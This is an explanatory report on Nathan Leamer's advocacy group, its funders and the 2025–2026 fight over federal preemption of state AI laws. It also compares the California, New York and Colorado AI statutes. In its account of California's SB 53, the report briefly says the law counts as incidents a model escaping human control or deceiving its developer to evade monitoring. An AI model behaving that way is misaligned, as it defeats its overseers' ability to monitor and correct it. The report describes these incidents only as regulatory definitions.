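# Nathan Leamer's case for federal preemption of state AI laws

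## Who Nathan Leamer is and what the preemption dispute is about

Nathan Leamer is an American technology-policy advocate and the executive director of Build American AI, a nonprofit that wants Congress to set one body of rules for artificial intelligence (AI) in place of the differing laws that states have begun to pass. Lawyers use the term preemption when federal law displaces state law. Since mid-2025, the White House, Republicans in Congress and a well-funded part of the AI industry have tried several times to override state AI laws, but as of December 2026 no federal statute does so. Some opponents agree that the country should eventually have a federal standard but object to losing the state rules before one exists.

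### From the FCC to Build American AI

Leamer worked in telecommunications before he turned to AI. In *Nathan Leamer*, a profile he wrote for the telecommunications trade association NATE, he recounts starting as a staffer in the Michigan legislature, following his boss to the US House of Representatives, and campaigning to make it easier for craft breweries to reach the market. He then helped build the technology program at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank. He next joined the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, telephone and broadband networks, as a policy adviser to Ajit Pai, its chairman from 2017 to 2021. He says he spent three years there.

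Between the FCC and Build American AI, he ran the telecommunications practice at Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, and then founded his own consultancy, Fixed Gear Strategies. He also led an advocacy group called Digital First Project, and he advised the Trump administration under its name in March 2025 in *Comment to the Record on the Development of an AI Action Plan* (Leamer, 2025). He called for more domestic chip production and data centers, federal purchasing that favors open technical standards, and measures against Chinese competition. He also called for more computing access for startups, so that a few dominant companies do not end up controlling AI. The comment does not mention state AI laws, which are the main concern of Build American AI.

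*The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*, an article in Transformer, reported that Digital First Project was not a separate legal entity. Leamer answered that it was "a project within American Resolve", a nonprofit that a Targeted Victory vice president had set up in 2022, when Leamer was also a vice president at Targeted Victory. According to American Resolve's tax filings, more than 75 percent of its spending in 2022 and 2023 went to Targeted Victory ($344,038 of $399,473 in 2023). Leamer also said that Transformer's funders were committed to "an ideological crusade to stop American leadership in AI". Transformer, which covers AI, publishes a list of its donors. When asked, Leamer did not provide one for Digital First Project, American Resolve or Build American AI. The filings don't show who gave the money, or whether any of the consultancy's clients shaped what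 Leamer wrote.

### The money behind the group

Build American AI belongs to a political network that appeared in August 2025, less than two months after the Senate rejected a proposed ban on state AI laws. The network centers on a super PAC called Leading the Future. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates, and it must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission. Fortune (2025) reported at the launch that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were backing a $100 million effort to support AI-friendly politicians of both parties and oppose those the network saw as holding the industry back. Zac Moffatt, a co-founder of Targeted Victory, runs the network with Josh Vlasto, who also speaks for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC.

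The nonprofit, Build American AI, followed in the autumn. Axios, in *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, described it as an offshoot of Leading the Future that would run issue ads and leave congressional races to the super PAC. The nonprofit planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the following spring. As a 501(c)(4) organization, it can lobby and advertise without publicly disclosing its donors.

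The super PAC's own money is easier to trace, and almost all of it came from four people. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* puts the committee's receipts at $75.5 million up to March 31, 2026. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, Greg and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each, and everyone else gave about half a million dollars in total. NOTUS also listed the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity among the 2025 donors. In April 2026 the network announced that Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, as Axios reported in *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The difference presumably consists of pledges and money raised by the affiliated groups. No public record identifies the donors of whatever part went to Build American AI.

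### What the group has done

The network first targeted Congress, starting a $10 million campaign in November 2025 for what Leamer described to CNBC as "a uniform national approach to AI". CNBC's report, which Newsio reprinted as *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy*, mentions television, digital and social media ads and a plan for 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in a single week. The previous Tuesday, President Trump had demanded "one Federal Standard" to replace the differing rules of the 50 states. Leamer shared a photo of himself at the White House that day and said he was there discussing "the need for a national AI framework". He clearly had access to the White House, but whether he influenced the president's post is unknown.

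Leamer also told CNBC that there was "broad public demand" for Congress to act. In February 2026 his group said it had more than 500,000 supporters and aimed to reach one million by Memorial Day. Axios, in *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters*, reported that the group had built the list through online petitions and digital outreach, and that the people on it call congressional offices, sign petitions and send letters but do not donate. The list is decent evidence that the group can generate calls to Congress, but weak evidence about public opinion, since a petition drive counts only the people who agree with it.

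By August 2026 the group had turned to data centers, which had become a campaign issue. It had about $50 million in cash, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*, and planned to spend millions on ads, research and local organizing, beginning in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. It also announced a super PAC, Building the Future, to support and oppose candidates in state and federal races, though it said it was focusing on issues for now. The group cited Colorado, Georgia and Texas as models for handling data center construction, and said the campaign would grow as legislatures drafted bills for 2027. The group thus accepts state rules for data centers even though it wants Washington to set the rules for AI. This is consistent with the administration's position, which also exempts state laws on data center infrastructure from the preemption it wants.

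### The race against Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target of the 2026 elections. Bores, a New York assemblyman and former computer engineer, sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's law on safety protocols for the largest AI developers. He was running in the Democratic primary for the Manhattan congressional seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. The super PAC, which is legally separate from Leamer's nonprofit, ran the effort against him. It had spent $444,352 against him when Transformer looked into Leamer's career in early 2026. An Associated Press report in Newsday later put the total at more than $7 million, and NOTUS put the final figure at roughly $8 million in *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*.

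Bores lost on June 23, 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026) reported that Micah Lasher led him by 39 percent to 35 with 85 percent of the vote counted. The $8 million that Leading the Future's network spent on attack ads could have decided a race this close, but the result can't separate the effect of those ads from Lasher's other advantages. Lasher was Nadler's chosen successor, and a super PAC with backing from Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million promoting him, more than the AI network spent attacking Bores. Axios, in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), doubted that the result would scare later candidates away from AI safety.

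Bores had industry money on his side too. The AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that advocates for AI safety, and one of the super PACs tied to it spent heavily to support him. Fortune (2026), citing Transformer's figures, put election spending by June at about $22 million for groups like Leading the Future and nearly $28 million for those favoring safety rules, and judged that AI companies had got very little for it. But Leading the Future had far more money left. It held $31.5 million at the end of June, even after sending $20 million to affiliates, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The three super PACs linked to Public First Action together had about $2.1 million.

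### Preemption and moratorium

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law prevails over state law. Congress can state in a statute which state laws it displaces, which is called express preemption. If Congress hasn't done so, a court may still find that a state law is displaced because it conflicts with a federal one, which is called implied preemption. A federal agency can also preempt state law, but only within the powers Congress has given it. A federal rule can be a ceiling, which bars stricter state laws, or a floor, which allows them and displaces only weaker ones.

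A moratorium bans states from making or enforcing AI laws, usually for a fixed number of years. When Congress imposes one, it uses its power to preempt state law, so the two ideas overlap. But people who argue for preemption normally have a federal rule in mind to replace the state laws, whereas a moratorium can stop the states without supplying any rule. A bill can have features of both. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 that paired a federal framework with a three-year preemption of state laws. A statute that displaced many state duties and created few federal ones would work much like a moratorium, whatever its title.

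Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a federal standard should be in place before state laws are preempted. Bores told CNBC in November 2025 that he strongly agreed there should eventually be a national standard, but he objected that the plans then under discussion would "stop the states from making any progress before the feds have solved the problem".

### The federal dispute, July 2025 to December 2026

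The first big attempt at federal preemption was a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that Republicans put into their 2025 budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1, 2025. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* credits the amendment to Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Marsha Blackburn. The rest of the bill passed the Senate by a single vote and became law on July 4, according to Inside Privacy. Senators agreed less than the 99 to 1 count suggests, because the vote came after weeks of negotiation and those who disliked this ban could still favor another form of preemption. By November, congressional Republicans were looking for a must-pass spending bill to attach a new version of the ban to.

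Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11, 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It complains of "50 different regulatory regimes" that make compliance harder, particularly for startups, and calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A president cannot void a state statute by order, so the text works through instructions to federal agencies:

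- The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court. One suggested ground was that such laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. This refers to the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that limits state laws which discriminate against or unduly burden trade between states, even where Congress has not acted.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to certain leftover money from BEAD, the federal program for extending broadband, as far as federal law allowed. Other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their discretionary grants.
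- The FCC was to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, was to explain when its own statute overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs.
- White House advisers were to draft a preemption bill for Congress. The draft could not touch otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure or the state's own purchase and use of AI.

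The order has produced less than it called for. The Justice Department created the task force on time, in a memorandum of January 9, 2026, titled *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*. The Commerce list was due on March 11 but was still missing after the Justice Department's first court intervention in late April, according to the law firm Jenner & Block in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The broadband penalty depends on that list, and the FCC's deadline runs from its publication, so the delay affected both. The White House did send Congress a legislative framework on March 20.

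The intervention was in Colorado, whose 2024 AI Act aimed to prevent discrimination by automated systems in areas such as lending and hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on April 24. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it made companies guard against unintended disparities between groups but exempted discrimination meant to promote diversity. This differs from the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, and Jenner & Block pointed out that the department did not mention effects on other states in its filing. Days after the filing, a magistrate judge paused enforcement at the joint request of xAI, the department and Colorado's own attorney general, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). On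 May 14, before any court had ruled on the suits, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement. Federal pressure may have contributed to the rewrite, but it produced no precedent that would bind another state.

In August the department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) describes the filing as a statement of interest, which gives the court the government's view of a case. In November the department created a second task force, separate from the one that challenges state laws. Its job is to coordinate the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, as Dille (2026) explained in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

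The FTC moved more slowly. On July 1, nearly four months past its deadline, it voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed statement under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, had made a similar argument about the president in December 2025. No court has settled the question. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast noted in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that none of the main federal attempts of the past year had been a statute.

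The November 2026 elections changed who would write a federal AI law. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and the Democratic sponsor of the leading House bill now wants federal law to be a floor, so that more protective state laws would survive. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith, Lisa Klaassen and Kate Klonick (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to outlast the elections but think the new Congress could still produce a federal standard.

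## Leamer's argument for one national rulebook

Leamer's case starts from the fact that a company trains an AI model once and then offers it everywhere, as it would a website, so a law passed in California or New York can affect people in other states. If every state writes its own rules, a company has to find out what each of them requires. In December 2025 Leamer objected to leaving American companies with "50 competing rulebooks". He says the costs hit small firms hardest, and that one national law would give all of them clarity. He also argues that if America doesn't lead in AI, China will set the terms on which the world uses it.

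Complying with many states' laws takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue, because a legal review costs roughly the same whatever the size of the company. If a review cost $100,000 per state, to use an illustrative figure, ten states would cost $1 million. That is half the annual revenue of a startup that takes in $2 million, and 0.01% of the revenue of a company that takes in $10 billion. Matt Perault, the head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, said in Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025) that a "state-by-state patchwork" was a particular problem for small companies. His firm's founders are the largest donors to Leading the Future.

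The multiplication overstates the cost if the laws overlap, since a company that meets the strictest one may already satisfy most of the others. The cost depends on how much the laws differ or conflict, and on whether they cover small firms.

The argument also combines two complaints about state rules, that they differ and that they are too strict. In a joint letter to Congress that Independent Women (2026) published in March, Leamer and 31 other signatories warned of "a patchwork of restrictive and inconsistent policies". A federal law as strict as the strictest state law would end the inconsistency but keep the restriction. So the case for uniform rules doesn't by itself support light ones, and Leamer needs the argument about China to do that.

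### How state laws are supposed to help China

Perault called the release of DeepSeek, a Chinese model that rivaled leading American ones in early 2025, a "Sputnik moment". *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, by policy staff at his firm, a16z, argues that if American developers spend heavily on working through differing state laws, they will have less to spend on their products, and users will turn to products from other countries, possibly including China and Russia. The coalition letter's signatories likewise said that without a consistent national standard the United States "risks ceding leadership to global competitors, including China".

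Leamer describes the competition more specifically in a Daily Wire op-ed, *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World's Global Superpowers*. There he worries less about China building the most capable model than about China flooding world markets with "good enough" AI, cheap enough to become the default for businesses and governments. He argues that most companies don't need the most advanced models. The op-ed is mainly an attack on Anthropic and names no state law, but its reasoning suggests that the harmful state laws would be those that make ordinary AI products more expensive or discourage Americans from releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. By the same reasoning, a reporting duty on a handful of the largest developers should matter much less.

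A state law can also raise American companies' costs without causing them to lose sales to China. State laws generally apply to anyone who does business in the state, so a Chinese company selling a chatbot in Colorado has the same duties as an American one. But a state attorney general would struggle to punish a laboratory in Hangzhou that only publishes its model's weights, and American firms could fairly complain about that. In foreign markets, where Leamer expects much of the contest to take place, state laws matter mostly because they make models more expensive to develop. The added cost would have to be large compared with spending on chips, electricity and salaries to change who wins. That seems unlikely for a law that mainly requires documents, but more plausible for one that requires companies to redesign products.

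Since August 2023, China has had national rules for generative AI services offered to the public, including security assessments for those able to influence public opinion. *Who Regulates AI*, a16z's policy newsletter, says China's advantage is that it is "moving fast to standardize and scale". That is a decent argument for having one rulebook, but it gives little guidance on how demanding the rulebook should be.

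### What Leamer would keep, and what the White House proposed

Leamer supports some rules, including protections for children and "basic safety standards". He has also described Trump's December 2025 order as leaving states room to protect consumers and address local concerns.

His description overstates the order's exemptions, which do not include consumer protection. Hayes, Schenck and colleagues (2025), in *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States*, gave laws on children and on state government use of AI as examples of state laws that would survive. The exemptions also restrict only the bill that White House advisers were to draft, so they do not stop the Justice Department from suing over a state consumer law.

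The legislative framework that followed in March 2026 is closer to what Leamer describes, and he has called it a "really good template". The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a short set of recommendations to Congress, not a bill. The administration wants Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", and it names three things that states should not do:

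- regulate AI development, which the administration considers inherently interstate and tied to foreign policy and national security;
- unduly burden the use of AI for something that would be lawful without AI;
- penalize developers when a third party breaks the law using their models.

States would keep their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud, and could apply them to AI companies. They would also keep their zoning powers over AI infrastructure and their control over how state agencies use AI. This matches what Leamer says states should be able to do.

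Most of the duties on companies concern children. Services that minors are likely to use would need an age check, such as a parent's attestation, and features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. Congress would also affirm that existing limits on collecting children's data apply to AI. The White House also suggests that Congress consider protecting people against unauthorized digital replicas of their voice or likeness. It would rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards rather than create a new federal body to write AI rules. Small businesses would get grants, tax incentives and technical help, which would address part of Leamer's complaint about costs without displacing any state law.

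The framework contains very little about the safety of frontier models, the most capable ones, which several laws define by the computing power used to train them. It recommends that national security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand these models and plan for their risks in consultation with developers. But no developer would have to test a model, publish a safety plan or report an accident. If Leamer's "basic safety standards" are meant to protect more than children, the framework he uses as a template lacks those broader standards. States could not fill the gap either, because a state law requiring tests, safety plans or accident reports would very probably count as regulating AI development.

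A national framework can be more substantial than this. The bipartisan House draft of June 2026, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, combines three-year preemption with duties on developers. According to a summary from Obernolte's office, frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to write, publish and follow a plan for assessing catastrophic risks and securing their models. Developers would also have to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it. Roll Call reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Even so, the draft would give companies the single rulebook that Leamer wants and replace some of what the states would lose.

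The White House version also may not make the rules much clearer. The text does not define an "undue" burden. A state law requiring a chatbot to disclose that it is not human protects consumers but applies only to AI, so lawyers could argue either way about whether it is a law of general applicability. Congress could settle such cases with careful definitions. Until it did, companies would be unsure what the courts will let states do, instead of what 50 legislatures will do.

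### The internet as a precedent

Defenders of preemption often cite the technology policy of the 1990s. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, where Leamer once worked, told Congress in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* that digital technology had been "born free" because of bipartisan decisions in that decade. He argued that America would not have become the leader in computing if it had allowed "50 State Computer Bureaus" to license every aspect of it.

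The history supports him in part. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 bars states and cities from keeping companies out of the telephone business. One of its provisions, Section 230, protects websites from liability for most of what their users post and overrides inconsistent state law. In 1998 Congress stopped states from imposing new taxes on internet access, at first for three years and later permanently. That ban is probably the best precedent for a moratorium, because Congress did not replace the state taxes with a federal one.

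But the 1996 Act also added regulation. It required established telephone companies to connect competitors to their networks and lease them parts of those networks, and it had state commissions arbitrate disputes over the terms. States could still protect consumers as long as they treated competitors evenly. Congress has also never imposed a general ban on state regulation of the internet. All 50 states have their own data breach notification laws, and many have their own privacy laws. This patchwork evidently didn't stop American internet companies from becoming the largest in the world as it formed, though they might have grown faster without it.

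A precedent from the FCC, Leamer's old agency, is less favorable to his case. In 2015 the FCC classified broadband as a telecommunications service under Title II of the Communications Act, which let it impose net neutrality rules forbidding internet providers to block or slow particular traffic. Under Pai, Leamer's former boss, the agency issued a 2018 order that moved broadband into the lightly regulated category of information services, under Title I, and repealed most of the rules. The order also barred states from imposing any requirement that the FCC had "repealed or decided to refrain from imposing", as Justia's *Mozilla Corp. v. FCC* (2019) summarizes it.

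In *Mozilla*, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld most of the repeal but struck down the ban on state rules. The FCC's strongest powers over broadband came from Title II. By reclassifying the service, the agency had "placed broadband outside of its Title II jurisdiction", the court wrote, as quoted by the law firm Wiley in *Federal Appeals Court Upholds Internet Reclassification Remands Specific Issues to FCC*. The FCC could therefore no longer use those powers to stop the states, and the judges found no other provision that gave it the power it claimed. The court left open whether a particular state law might conflict with the order. California passed its own net neutrality law, and in 2022 another appeals court refused to block it.

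Judge Stephen Williams dissented from this part of the decision, and his objection remains the best reply in favor of preemption. Without preemption, he wrote, broadband would be subject to state regulation "in which the most intrusive will prevail", as The Volokh Conspiracy quotes him. A company that can't easily run its network differently in each state will follow the strictest rule everywhere, so one state can undo a national decision not to regulate. The same could happen with AI, particularly with laws about how companies train models. Williams identified a real problem, but the majority found that Congress had not given the FCC the authority to solve it.

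Another appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, was friendlier to the FCC's approach, holding in 2018 that Minnesota could not regulate a cable company's internet-based phone service because doing so conflicted with a federal policy of nonregulation. The Federalist Society's *The Preemption Predicament Over Broadband Internet Access Services* explains the problems that *Mozilla* created for this theory. When the Supreme Court declined to hear the Minnesota case, Justice Clarence Thomas also doubted that a mere policy of nonregulation counts as law that can displace state law. The dispute matters for Trump's December order, which relies on the FCC and FTC to preempt state AI laws under statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes.

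In its 2018 order, the FCC kept a rule requiring internet providers to disclose how they manage their networks, and argued that disclosure, together with antitrust and consumer protection law, would be enough. The court accepted this reluctantly, calling the agency's analysis of those other laws "anemic" (edited opinion in Carolina Academic Press, 2020). The White House framework would rely on general law for AI in much the same way, but without a comparable duty on frontier developers to disclose what they are doing.

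### What Congress can do

*Mozilla* limits agencies. Congress has much more room to preempt state laws, though the Constitution restricts how it may do so. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorize sports betting. The Court reasoned that Congress can regulate people and companies but cannot order state legislatures to pass a law or to refrain from passing one.

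A valid preemption provision must therefore meet two requirements. First, it must rest on a power that the Constitution gives Congress, such as the power over interstate commerce, because the clause that makes federal law supreme does not itself give Congress any power. Second, it must be best read as regulating private actors, by giving them rights or placing restrictions on them. The provision in the betting law failed the second requirement because it neither gave anyone a federal right to run a sportsbook nor barred anyone from opening one.

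Some critics think a moratorium on state AI laws would fail for similar reasons. A contributor to Just Security argued that it is "likely unconstitutional" for Congress to decline to regulate AI while also forbidding the states to regulate it. This probably goes too far. In *Murphy*, the U.S. Supreme Court treated the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 as valid preemption, even though Congress had removed federal controls and then barred states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services. Although the Act's wording sounds like an order to the states, the Court said that in substance it gives airlines a federal right to operate subject only to certain federal constraints. Congress could write an AI law the same way, giving developers a right to build and offer models subject to whatever federal rules it chose. A bare ban on state legislation would be riskier, but a competent drafter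 could avoid most of the risk.

A separate question is whether Congress should preempt state laws before it has rules of its own. Thierer defended doing so in 2025, calling for a "learning period moratorium" on excessive AI regulation, on the grounds that legislators don't yet know enough to write good rules and that bad ones are hard to remove. The reply in Just Security also starts from ignorance, but concludes that states should be free to experiment because nobody has a ready-made design for regulating such a general technology. Thierer's proposal would be more convincing if it included reporting duties, since without them a government would learn little about AI systems during the pause. Opinion on the right has moved somewhat in this direction. By March 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) described a consensus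 that there should be no preemption without a national framework, though it acknowledged that the framework's contents were still undecided.

### Whether state AI laws are already invalid

Leamer's point that AI crosses state lines is a good reason to think Congress may regulate it. Some of his allies draw a stronger conclusion. Baker and Depp (2025), in *A Federal AI Moratorium Is the America-First Policy the Constitution Requires*, say that state attempts to regulate AI violate the Commerce Clause. Ashley Baker signed the same March letter as Leamer, but the letter does not make this claim. If the claim is correct, courts could strike down state AI laws now, under the dormant Commerce Clause, without waiting for Congress.

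The Supreme Court made that much harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures, wherever the farm was. California imports almost all of its pork, so nearly all the cost of changing the farms fell on other states. The producers argued that a state law may not have the practical effect of controlling business in other states. All nine justices rejected this as a general rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch observed that many state laws affect conduct elsewhere in a national market, and that the doctrine mainly targets protectionist laws, which favor a state's own businesses over outsiders.

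State AI laws usually apply to in-state and out-of-state companies alike. A protectionism claim would be especially odd against California, where many of the leading AI developers are based. So California's law is not unconstitutional just because a Texas company must change its model to do business there.

An AI company could still challenge a state law under an older test, which allows a court to strike down an evenhanded law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. The producers lost on this test too, but the justices divided over the reasons, and six of them would keep it in some form. A company might succeed by proving that a particular law imposes very large costs outside the state for very little benefit inside it. It would need evidence about that law, and the number of other states with AI laws would not be enough. The Justice Department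 did not make this argument in the Colorado case.

Gorsuch also noted that Congress can displace state laws on pork. It can do the same with state AI laws, which fits Leamer's preference for a federal statute. Until Congress passes one, the burden he attributes to state laws is mostly a reason to change them, not a reason for courts to ignore them.

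## What the California, New York and Colorado laws require, and whom they burden

In May 2026 Leamer said that compliance costs were driving small AI companies out of Colorado, and that California's laws were having the same effect. He did not name particular statutes. This matters because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to companies that train the largest models, while Colorado's AI Act applies to companies of any size. Colorado's act had not yet taken effect when he spoke, so any company that had already left because of it was reacting to costs it expected or to the cost of preparing.

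### The frontier laws in California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before. It took effect on January 1, 2026, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety law in the country. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer, and it counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

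A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it tests its models for catastrophic risk, what it does about the risks it finds, and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

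The company must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. The law protects staff who work on these risks from retaliation, and the company must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

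Frontier developers below the revenue line have fewer duties. They must publish basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. Such incidents include a loss of control that injures someone and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The law's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large developers.

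New York ended up with nearly the same law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but complained in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and signed them on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original article with one that repeats most of California's definitions and duties word for word. It also adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

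The table sets the two frontier laws beside SB 26-189, the law with which Colorado replaced its 2024 Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Colorado SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds | Developers and deployers of tools that materially influence important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending; no size threshold |
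| Main duties | Safety framework, model reports, summaries of internal risk assessments, whistleblower protection | Safety framework, model reports, summaries of internal risk assessments, ownership filing, fees | Documentation for business customers; notice, explanation, data correction and human review for individuals |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None |
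| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $20,000 per violation |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

The California and New York frontier laws still differ in some ways. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, while New York's 72-hour deadline can start as soon as the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. New York also requires a large developer to file a statement every two years naming its main owners, and to pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The developer's safety framework must describe "in detail" how it handles each risk, a phrase that California's statute does not use. But the New York amendment has no counterpart to California's whistleblower rules.

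The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, calls the result "another unique state standard". That is legally correct, but a company can comply with both laws without duplicating most of the work. It can publish a single framework for both states that is detailed enough for New York, adopt the 72-hour deadline everywhere, and send its reports to two offices. New York also requires a filing and a fee, but these are small burdens for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

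The laws could still diverge. The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services that administers the state's Act can add reporting requirements by regulation, and two regulators may interpret the same wording differently.

Both statutes let state officials accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's, if the federal government adopts rules at least as strict. California also barred its cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, which suggests that its legislature shares some of Leamer's dislike of patchworks, at least at the local level.

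### Colorado's law and its replacement

Colorado's 2024 Act, SB 24-205, covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in, consequential decisions about people. Both developers, which build the systems, and deployers, which use them to make decisions, had a duty of reasonable care. The Act also required risk-management programs and, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, annual impact assessments.

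Governor Jared Polis signed the Act with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. In his signing letter, he warned that a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation and competition, which is close to Leamer's complaint. Legislators couldn't agree on a rewrite in 2025, and a special session that year only postponed the start to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

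Polis signed SB 26-189 after xAI's lawsuit had put the 2024 Act on hold. The new law dropped the earlier Act's duty of care, impact assessments and risk-management programs. A comparison in Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* shows that it also replaced joint and several liability, under which one company can end up paying for another's share of the harm, with liability according to fault. The rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The remaining duties are mainly to document AI tools, tell people when a company uses one to make a decision about them, and let them contest the result.

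Enforcement is also fairly mild. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, a company normally gets 60 days to fix a violation before facing a lawsuit, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

In early December 2026, the replacement is still a few weeks from taking effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted in May that xAI's challenge could delay it. According to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026), the suit was continuing in October and enforcement of the 2024 Act remained suspended. The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by January 1 and was still taking comments on a draft in late October.

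### A startup and a frontier developer

Suppose a startup with $20 million in annual revenue sells software that scores job applicants, built on a model it licenses from a larger company. It has no obligations under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because it has not trained a frontier model. Fine-tuning the licensed model on hiring data shouldn't change that. Both statutes count fine-tuning toward a model's total computing, but they define a frontier developer by the computing the company itself has used or plans to use. For a sense of scale, New York's original bill paired the 10^26 threshold with a requirement that the computing cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

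Colorado's new law does apply to the startup. If employers use the startup's scores to choose whom to interview, it counts as a developer under the law. It must give each employer a description of the tool's intended uses and known limitations, the categories of data used to train it (as far as the startup knows them), and instructions for monitoring and human review. It must also tell employers about important updates and keep records for three years.

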